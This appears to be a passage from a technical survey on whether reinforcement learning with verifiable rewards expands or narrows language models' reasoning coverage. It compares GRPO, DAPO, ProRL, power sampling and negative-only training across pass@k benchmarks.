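They compared this with GRPO models trained on the MATH training set. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval).

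| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

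On the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO in mathematics, which GRPO was trained on, and beat it in programming. GRPO scored higher on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Power sampling looks much stronger on Phi, mainly because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Lowering the temperature accounts for much of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained.

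Power sampling also kept the base model's range on MATH500. Its pass@k was above GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k. However, it generates about 8.84 times as many tokens per answer. Karan and Du estimate that sampling a set of problems this way takes about as much compute as generating the rollouts for one GRPO epoch over the same number of problems with groups of 8. But a model is trained only once, while power sampling needs the extra compute for every new question.

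Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that the power distribution is itself a tilt, with the base model's own log-probability as the reward. Substituting r(y) = log π0(y) into the formula for the tilt gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(log π0(y)/β) = π0(y)^(1 + 1/β)

so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. This is a different target from the one in RLVR, because it rewards confidence rather than correctness. In the three-answer problem, where the wrong answer starts at 89.9%, the power distribution with α = 4 would be wrong 99.98% of the time. It also turns odds of 100 to 1 between two right answers into odds of 100 million to 1, whereas a tilt with a correctness reward leaves them alone. Nothing in the formula therefore guarantees the variety that Karan and Du observed, and their short sampling runs may have stopped before reaching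 the full power distribution.

Whether sharpening helps depends on how well confidence tracks correctness. Tomihari and Sato prove that as α increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that reward and log π0(y) under the current power distribution. When they repeated the test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 50.8% to 71.4%, while low temperature alone gave 68.3%. A network with random weights stayed at zero. They also trained the model on its own power samples for 500 problems, after which it scored 72.2% at low temperature without the compute-intensive sampler.

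These results support part of Yue and colleagues' interpretation, since much of GRPO's improvement to the first-attempt accuracy of these Qwen models can be obtained from the base model without any information about which answers are right. The results do not show that GRPO works by producing the power distribution. In Karan and Du's comparison, GRPO's answers were even more concentrated among those most likely under the base model than the answers from power sampling were, and GRPO's pass@k levelled off sooner.

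### How many base-model successes are lucky guesses?

AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly 1,024 times would hit the right answer to a given problem with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. On a set of 30 problems, it would get about 19 right. Real models do not guess uniformly, but pass@k with this many attempts clearly cannot distinguish reasoning from lucky guessing.

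Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, named for the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. Since there were too many solutions to check by hand, they used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. They ran it three times on each solution and calculated scores under three rules, which accepted the reasoning if at least one, most or all of the runs judged it correct.

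They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with DAPO-32B and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, DAPO-32B stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised its solutions. For example, the judge rejected a base-model solution in which the model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square but still got the right number.

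The advantage did not extend to every test. On MATH500 and AMC, the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning if it had enough attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They also found no clear difference at large k, even in CoT-Pass@K, between a distilled 7B model and a version that had further reinforcement learning in mathematics.

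The judge can err in both directions. If it sometimes accepts faulty reasoning, 1,024 attempts give it many chances to credit the base model wrongly, so the true advantage of DAPO-32B could be larger than measured. But its instructions were to count missing steps as errors, which could penalise a short, valid solution. Having the same judge check each solution three times reduces random errors but not a consistent bias towards fuller explanations. Wen and colleagues inspected some cases by hand and list their reliance on an automated judge as a limitation. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) called pass@k itself a flawed measure of reasoning. In the 2026 version, they limit this criticism to mathematics and accept pass@k for programming.

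The reward depends only on the final answer, so the tilt multiplies the probability of a lucky answer by the same factor as that of a well-reasoned one. Suppose 1% of the base model's attempts use sound reasoning and are always right, while the other 99% are unsound and right 1% of the time by luck. About half of its right answers are then lucky. The tilt makes nearly every answer right, but about half are still lucky. We should therefore count the base model's lucky guesses in the sampling efficiency gap when using it to measure distance from the tilt, but not when measuring how much sound reasoning the training failed to bring out.

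Real training does not seem to keep these proportions fixed. Wen and colleagues prove that if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, GRPO gives it a positive average advantage in large groups:

(1 − q)(a − b)/σ

Here q is the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a and b are the chances of a right answer with sound and unsound reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The tilt also increases the share of sound reasoning, because it removes wrong answers, so this alone does not distinguish GRPO from the tilt. But when Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the share of sound reasoning among right answers also rose, on training problems of all difficulties. The tilt would have left that share unchanged on each problem. Sound reasoning learned on one problem may have carried over to others, or the gradient may have favoured sound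 solutions where they were already the more common kind of right answer. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time, but for the median problem only about 70% of the right answers had sound reasoning. When the reward depends only on the answer, GRPO learns nothing more from a group once all its rollouts are right.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and checked some solutions by hand. They looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where lucky guesses should matter most. The table gives the number of problems with at least one correct answer backed by valid reasoning.

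| Hardest solved problems | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME, the researchers removed 12 of the 30 problems because Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally guess the answer without showing reasoning. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems, but they left one out because the model's reasoning skipped steps. The pass@k curves for the filtered set resembled the original ones.

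These checks show that luck does not explain all of the base model's rare successes. But they cover few problems, and the AIME check used 7B models trained on easier mathematics, not the 32B pair that Wen and colleagues studied. Judging reasoning by hand is also difficult. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later computes 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. A strict judge would reject the solution, although the equation behind its final step is sound.

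Programming offers a cleaner test, because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. In their conference talk, Yue and colleagues answer the objection with their programming results, Minerva's complex answers and the manual checks. In the programming results, the starting models caught up with both CodeR1-Zero and DeepCoder-14B. But Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had higher pass@k than the distilled 7B model it started from on most of six LiveCodeBench versions, at up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same distilled model, also stayed ahead on the newest version, and its lead at large k came entirely from the medium and hard problems.

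Guessing cannot explain this disagreement, and the use of a distilled starting model cannot either, because DeepCoder-14B also had one. The remaining differences include model size, training data and the length and method of training. In the talk, Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current RLVR in the open-source community and say that there are very few problems, rather than none, that only the trained model can solve. They also report the same result as for the smaller models in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral that they considered close to the frontier at the time.

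## Prolonged training: the ProRL models re-measured question by question

The longest training run that Yue and colleagues followed lasted 450 steps, so a longer one might have ended differently. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that it would. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL* attributes the evidence for narrowing to runs that stopped after a few hundred steps, before the models had time to explore. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that *ProRL* also argues that base models catch up only in domains where they were already well trained. *ProRL* therefore claims that long and varied training lets a model solve problems the base model misses even under extensive sampling.

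The ProRL models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and were trained using GRPO with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The training also filtered out groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, as DAPO does, and set separate limits on how far an update could raise or lower an answer's probability. Because successive resets multiply the tilts together, the ideal result is a very strong tilt of the original model. A loss of coverage on the training questions would again mean that the run had not reached that result.

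### Gains and losses, counted by question

Two models can have the same pass@k and still solve different questions. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, therefore compared the starting and trained models question by question. They called a question preserved if each model produced at least one verified answer, gained if only the trained model did, lost if only the starting model did, and never solved if neither did. The questions covered mathematics, science, programming, logic, language and factual knowledge.

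| Trained model | Attempts (maths / other) | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
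| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 256 / none | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (maths with images) | 8,192 / none | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. The first version of ProRL-1.5B gained 36 questions and lost 163, while v2 gained 48 and lost 175, so both ended 127 questions behind their starting model.

Some of these changes are luck. If two identical models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, only one of them will solve it nearly half the time. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as ProRL's would almost never happen, and one as uneven as AceReason-Nemotron-7B's would happen about once in 300 tries. For Phi-4, OLMo and OVR, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

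The ratio of losses to gains also depends on how many questions the starting model could solve. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 questions and missed 841, so there were three times as many to lose as to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the missed ones. The net loss is still real, because two identical models would show equal losses and gains whatever the sizes of the two groups.

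Guessing distorts some of the mathematics results. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 25. With that many attempts, uniform guessing would solve any given AIME problem with probability 99.97%, so this difference is little evidence about reasoning. The programming results are harder to explain by guessing. Across three sets of programming problems, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 37 problems and gained 16. It also lost 22 questions and gained none on Minerva, where free-form answers make guessing harder.

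The larger number of attempts may also explain part of the disagreement over programming. Wen and colleagues found AceReason-Nemotron-7B ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench at up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues used 2,048 attempts on version 5 and found that the trained model solved 202 problems and the starting model solved 203.

As a check independent of the two models' own samples, they measured perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. For AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, the perplexity of Sonnet's solutions rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under ProRL. For olympiad questions it had gained, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. The fall is more informative than the rise, because perplexity also rose on AIME 2024 questions that neither model solved, from 8.76 to 14.91. ProRL may therefore have drifted away from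 the way other models write.

### The puzzles where ProRL expected to win

The counts above leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles that was part of ProRL's training data. Wu and colleagues tested it separately, focusing on tasks that the ProRL paper had identified as hard for the base model. The ProRL model had learned the format the checker required, but the base model wrote fractions in mathematical markup or put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, and the checker rejected these answers even when they were right. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues first clarified the instructions and made the checker accept equivalent forms.

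Both models eventually solved every question on nine of the fifteen plotted tasks. ProRL kept a lead on three of the other six, and the base model overtook it on the remaining three. The table shows two of the nine tasks and all six of the others.

| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
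| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| arc_1d (rows of digits) | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| boxnet (structured answers) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| leg_counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| family_relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| power_function | 46.5% | 62.4% | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |

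The dice task shows how much the sampling budget matters. The base model had solved only 48% of the questions after 1,024 attempts at each, but all of them by 8,192. Stopping at 1,024 would have made it look as if ProRL had added a new ability on the rest. In graph colouring with 20 vertices, the base model's coverage was still rising steeply at the largest budget, from 76.2% at 2,048 attempts to 90.1% at 4,096.

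ProRL's lead looks more durable on boxnet, where it widened from 7 points at one attempt to 15 at 16,384. But the base model reached 34.5% with 16,384 attempts, about what ProRL reached with 512. On arc_1d, the base model needed about eight times as many attempts to match ProRL. These results are consistent with training greatly raising success rates that were low but above zero. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the base model can often carry out the individual steps and that training makes it more reliable at combining them.

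The losses look different, because ProRL's coverage stopped rising after a few attempts. On leg_counting, it reached 30% at two attempts and stayed there through 1,024, so ProRL kept failing on the other 70% of questions while the base model solved some of them. On power_function, it stayed at 90.1% from eight attempts onwards. ProRL must either have departed from the tilt during training or learned patterns from its training puzzles that led to wrong answers on these questions.

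### Supervised training on the same problems

Any further training could cause the losses. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. They gave each model 256 attempts per question.

| Test | Supervised, 1 attempt | DAPO, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Supervised, 256 attempts | DAPO, 256 attempts |
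|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.2% | 85.0% | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 36.0% | 40.8% | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% |

DAPO matched or beat supervised training with one attempt per question, but with 256 attempts it did worse on every test except AIME 2024. On a sixth test, OlympiadBench, coverage rose from 78.2% to 81.8% with supervised training and fell to 72.9% with DAPO. Excluding AIME 2024, supervised training gained 97 questions and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110.

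Further training therefore does not have to reduce coverage. But the supervised model learned from complete worked solutions. If a stronger model wrote those solutions, the supervised model had the same advantage as a distilled model.

Wu and colleagues also followed a DAPO run on ProRL's starting model for 300 steps. On OlympiadBench, the number of questions gained over the starting model fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost grew from 22 to 61. Pass@256 fell from 88.0% before training to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, it briefly rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, then ended at 66.7%. Coverage shrank over this run, but 300 steps is the short training that ProRL objected to, so the run cannot show what several thousand steps with resets would have done.

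### Varied wording, fewer answers

Developers often monitor entropy to see whether a model is still exploring. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question on five mathematics tests and measured it in two ways. Token entropy is the average uncertainty in the model's choice of the next token:

H_token = −Σ π(v)·log π(v), averaged over positions

where v runs over the vocabulary. Answer entropy applies the same formula to the share of the 32 responses that ended in each final answer.

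| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

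ProRL and DAPO-32B became less certain about each token, while their final answers became more concentrated. An answer entropy of 1.30 corresponds to about 3.7 equally common answers, and 0.66 to about 1.9. Token and answer entropy can move in opposite directions because a model can word the same solution in many ways. Response length doesn't explain the difference, since ProRL's responses became shorter and DAPO-32B's became longer.

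An ideal tilt can lower or raise answer entropy. When a question has one right answer, the tilt usually lowers entropy because it makes wrong answers less likely. But in an example from Wu and colleagues, a right answer has a probability of 10% and the tilt multiplies its odds by nine, which raises accuracy to 50% and entropy from 0.325 to 0.693. A fall in entropy is therefore not a fault in itself, and to identify narrowing we need to know which answers a model stopped giving. Concentration on wrong answers, which ProRL's repeated failures on leg_counting suggest, would depart from the tilt, but the loss of wrong answers alone would not.

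Token entropy may not reliably show whether a model is keeping its coverage during a long training run, since ProRL's coverage fell even though its token entropy rose.

### Does a second stage of exploration begin later?

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. In the first, the model reinforces good answers that it already samples often. In the second, those answers have little probability left to gain, so rarer and better ones can catch up. In their analysis, each answer's logit follows the same ordinary gradient rule as in the three-answer problem, so a rare answer's logit barely moves at first.

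Their demonstration has a common action with a positive reward, a rare one with a higher reward, and a third with no reward. The common action becomes dominant first. Later, when a sample includes the rare action, the common action's reward is below average, so that action starts to lose probability.

This second stage depends on the rare action getting a higher reward. In RLVR, every right answer gets a reward of 1, so the gradient never makes a rare right answer as likely as a common one. Yao and colleagues reply that effective rewards can differ because GRPO multiplies each reward by the ratio of the current model's probability to that of the older copy that produced the rollout. But this ratio is close to 1 when the rollouts are fresh, and there is no reason for it to be higher for better solutions.

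Unequal rewards more plausibly come from a choice made early in an answer. Suppose one opening leads to a right answer 60% of the time and another 90%, but the model picks the better one only once in 1,000. With exact gradients and only these two openings, the log-odds of the better one at first grow at a rate of 2 × 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.3, or about 0.0006. The better opening would take about 1,700 units of time to become the more common choice, compared with the 13 units in which the three-answer problem reached 90% accuracy. Longer training would help with a slow second stage like this, but it would be improving a prompt that the model already solves 60% of the time, and a prompt with no successes has no first stage to complete.

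Yao and colleagues also tested a remedy, GRPO-N, which keeps only the updates that make below-average answers less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 46.7% for both the base model and ordinary GRPO but 66.7% for GRPO-N, a difference of six problems. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test outside the training domain, pass@256 was 100% for the base model, 90.6% for GRPO and 100% for GRPO-N. Guessing almost always succeeds within 256 attempts at a multiple-choice question, so GRPO's lower score means that the GRPO-trained model kept repeating wrong choices.

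GRPO-N's advantage must come from differences in sampling noise, the effect of clipping or the relative weight of each prompt, because the exact gradient on each prompt can't explain it. The average of ∇log π(y) over a model's own answers is zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, the part of the exact gradient that raises the probability of right answers therefore points in the same direction as the part that lowers the probability of wrong ones, and removing either changes only the speed of training. GRPO-N may help because it doesn't reinforce whichever right answers happened to appear in a batch.

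The experiments offer little direct support for the two stages. Entropy fell and then recovered under GRPO-N and under GSPO, a variant that computes probability ratios for whole answers instead of single tokens. Under ordinary GRPO, entropy collapsed and did not recover. A long GRPO run in which coverage first fell and then rose would be much stronger evidence.

### Primacy bias

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that pretraining makes hard problems slow to learn, because a model tends to keep relying on the features it learned first, which suit the problems it can already solve. They call this tendency primacy bias.

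They first tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where they could control pretraining. The most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. Coverage shrank when GRPO started from the pretrained network but not when it started from random weights. Training mainly on the rare digits raised coverage at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones.

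For language models, they asked whether reinforcement learning changes a model's features at all. If it barely does, the first-order approximation

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·(θ − θ0)

should reproduce the trained model, where f gives the logits and θ0 are the parameters before training. For four models trained with GRPO or DAPO, the KL divergence between the real model and this approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it was 12.7 and 17.9.

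Part of the contrast may reflect how far each model moved, because a first-order approximation gets worse with distance and the researchers did not match the models on distance. The small values still matter for the base model barrier, because Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved their theorem for a model with fixed features, and the values suggest that this assumption may be less artificial for reinforcement learning than it first appears.

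Nguyen and colleagues next varied the difficulty of the training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH training set, discarded the problems the trained model never solved, and split the rest into easy and hard according to its accuracy on them. They then trained new copies of the starting model for 512 steps on the hard problems, the easy ones or the full set.

| Pass@128 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
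|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage best, although its gain on MATH-500 was about one question. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it again did better than training on the full set on all three tests, but coverage on OlympiadBench still fell from 61.0% to 57.8%. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be noise.

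Extending the hard-problem run from 512 to 2,048 steps lowered pass@128 overall, but pass@128 kept rising on questions the base model had never solved. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model was learning new problems while forgetting old ones. Looking only at questions the base model failed exaggerates this gain, because its score on them starts at zero and fresh samples from the base model would probably solve a few. This selection effect cannot easily explain why the score rose steadily over training, or why the full set produced less improvement.

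They apply the same reasoning to ProRL, arguing that new successes raise coverage on unfamiliar tasks, where there is little to forget, but are hidden by losses in mathematics. Wu and colleagues' results fit this only in part. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 39 questions outside mathematics and 9 within it, but it also lost a larger share of the questions its starting model could solve outside mathematics (9.8%, compared with 4.4% in mathematics). On Reasoning Gym, the base model started low on both boxnet (2.4%) and leg_counting (4%), yet ProRL kept its lead on boxnet and fell behind on leg_counting, so a weak start alone does not predict which way a task will go. Nguyen and colleagues did not include ProRL among the models they compared with the first-order approximation, so whether its longer training changed the features remains untested.

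### A run at frontier scale

The language models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters. There appears to be no public comparison of a frontier-scale model with its base model over hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem, apart from Yue and colleagues' preliminary check on Magistral Medium. The nearest evidence is Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a programming model built from the 1.04-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. Its average performance and best-of-K performance (the best result among K attempts) both rose on held-out tasks during reinforcement learning.

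The recipe differed from standard GRPO in ways that could protect coverage. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, and gave harder tasks more weight later in training. But the report does not state K, and it tracks progress from the start of reinforcement learning, after Cursor had given Kimi K2.5 further pretraining and supervised training on code. In many of the smaller comparisons, the trained model also led at low k, and the base model overtook it only after dozens or hundreds of attempts.

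Cursor takes the result as a sign that training did more than reweight a fixed pool of solutions. The rise in best-of-K is evidence against simple narrowing, but it does not rule out reweighting, because an exact tilt would also raise both averages.

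## Why coverage falls during training, and what happens when solved problems are left out

If a run teaches a model some problems while it forgets others, the choice of training problems may decide which effect wins. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most updates in a standard run go to problems that can no longer add to coverage. Suppose one of eight rollouts is right and the success rate p really is 1/8. Pass@256 on that problem is then

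1 − (7/8)^256 = 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

A further small rise in p increases pass@k at a rate given by its derivative, k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 256, this rate falls from 256 at p = 0 to about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Yuan and colleagues call training beyond this point overtraining.

A problem solved once in eight attempts may have a success rate p far below 1/8. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will occasionally succeed within eight, and its pass@256 is only 23%. If we treat all success rates as equally likely beforehand, the average chance of failing all 256 new attempts after one success in eight is about 0.1%. That is far above the 10⁻¹⁵ for p = 1/8 but still small, so the argument holds for most problems with at least one success.

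Saturation explains why these updates cannot help, but not why they lower pass@k on test problems. Raising p on a problem never lowers pass@k on that same problem, even if common correct answers replace rare ones. The losses on test problems must therefore come through the shared parameters, for example when a method that works on the training problems replaces one that a test problem needed. The tilt doesn't cause such losses because its formula treats each prompt separately.

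### Twenty passes through the same problems

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through the roughly 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. They used a plain policy gradient with eight rollouts per problem, a reward of +1 or −1 and no KL penalty. The share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. The table averages the scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench.

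| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

In the first five epochs, pass@1 rose by 11 points and pass@256 fell by 4.5. In the last 15, pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points while pass@256 fell by another 4.6. Training for too long therefore explains only about half of the drop in pass@256.

### Did unsolved problems become solvable?

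Yuan and colleagues also followed individual problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. They counted a problem as unsolved if the base model failed all 256 attempts, which it did on 265 of 976 problems.

| Checkpoint | Newly solved | With at least 2 right answers | With at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| Epoch 20 | 38 | 17 | 3 |

By epoch 20, the model had also lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

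To check for sampling noise, they suppose that a problem's success rate never changed and that c successes occurred in the two sets of 256 attempts combined. The chance that all c fall in the later set is

C(256, c)/C(512, c)

This is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. Yuan and colleagues accept that an entry with one success is weak evidence, but consider five or more successes hard to attribute to chance.

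The test is meant for a single problem chosen in advance, not for the most striking few out of 265. Even without training, the base model would solve some of these problems in another 256 attempts. Among the lost problems alone, the base model solved 61 exactly once. If success rates very close to zero are at least as common as slightly higher ones, a second set of base-model samples would therefore solve at least about 30 of the 265. If low success rates are evenly spread, about one in 16 of the problems solved in that second set would have five or more successes, so three out of 70 is no more than expected by chance.

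The 38 entries at epoch 20 are therefore weak evidence that training widened coverage. The 70 at epoch 2 are somewhat stronger evidence, but the estimate of 30 is a minimum because it leaves out problems that had one success and were not lost. A second set of base-model samples would be the direct control. Yuan and colleagues also report that 134 of the 265 problems entered at at least one of six checkpoints, but the model had 1,536 attempts across those checkpoints, compared with the base model's 256.

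Formatting may also explain some entries. The scores in the paper's main comparison imply only about 211 unsolved problems on the same three tests. That comparison accepts a correct answer in any box in the response, which raised the base model's scores on every test. If entries were counted under a stricter rule, some of the problems may count as newly solved because the model learned to put its answer in the expected place.

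The losses are harder to explain by noise because they outnumber the gains four to one and 32 of the lost problems had at least five successes under the base model.

Yuan and colleagues infer that a model may have learned something new even if its aggregate pass@k fell. This is correct, because a net loss of 114 problems is compatible with any number of gains. But it doesn't show that the model did learn something new, and the entry counts provide little evidence that it did.

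### Learning when every rollout fails

In their other test, they trained versions that updated only on problems with exactly zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts. Training only on problems with zero correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower it by progressively larger amounts.

Where GRPO would make no update, Yuan and colleagues gave each wrong rollout a reward of −1 without normalising within the group, so the update pushes down all eight sampled errors. To see how this can help without a single right example, let g₊ be the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's right answers and g₋ the average over its wrong ones. The average over all answers is zero, so

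p·g₊ + (1 − p)·g₋ = 0, and therefore −g₋ = (p/(1 − p))·g₊

Lowering the probability of a random error thus moves the model, on average, in the same direction as reinforcing a right answer, but p/(1 − p) times as far. Some of the probability taken from the error goes to right answers that the model has not sampled. In the three-answer problem, one update against the wrong answer raises the log-probability of the common right answer by 0.181 times the learning rate and that of the rare one by 0.082 times the learning rate.

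We can also work out what objective the restricted training follows. All eight rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. Ignoring clipping and adjustments for answer length, the average update from such groups, summed over the eight rollouts, is

8(1 − p)⁷·∇p = ∇[1 − (1 − p)⁸]

The expression in square brackets is pass@8. Training only on zero-success groups is therefore an ordinary policy gradient on pass@8 instead of pass@1, which helps explain why it protects coverage.

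Since ∇p is p·g₊, the update's strength is proportional to p(1 − p)⁷, which is largest at p = 1/8. The update is about 50 times weaker than this for a prompt with a success rate of one in 1,000. Most of the signal can therefore come from prompts that the model solves fairly often but happened to miss. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-success group is mixed. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% still yields no success in eight rollouts about 87% of the time. The experiment supports giving hard prompts more weight, but it does not show that the model learned from prompts it could almost never solve.

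Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, provide further evidence that a model can learn from errors alone. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, once using only the wrong rollouts and once using only the right ones. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2% / 96.9% | 6.1% / 46.7% |
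| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7% / 96.9% | 10.0% / 53.3% |
| Right rollouts only | 74.1% / 91.2% | 11.6% / 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% / 95.5% | 10.3% / 50.0% |

On MATH, training on errors improved pass@1 nearly as much as GRPO did and kept the base model's pass@256. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are one to three problems. As with GRPO-N, the exact gradient on each prompt cannot explain the differences between these runs.

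Zhu and colleagues interpret training on errors as refining what the model already knows, because the probability taken from a wrong token goes mainly to alternatives that the model already finds likely. Those alternatives may also be wrong. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) points out that a failed solution can contain many sound steps, but common methods penalize all its tokens equally. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

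### Bayesian Boundary Gating

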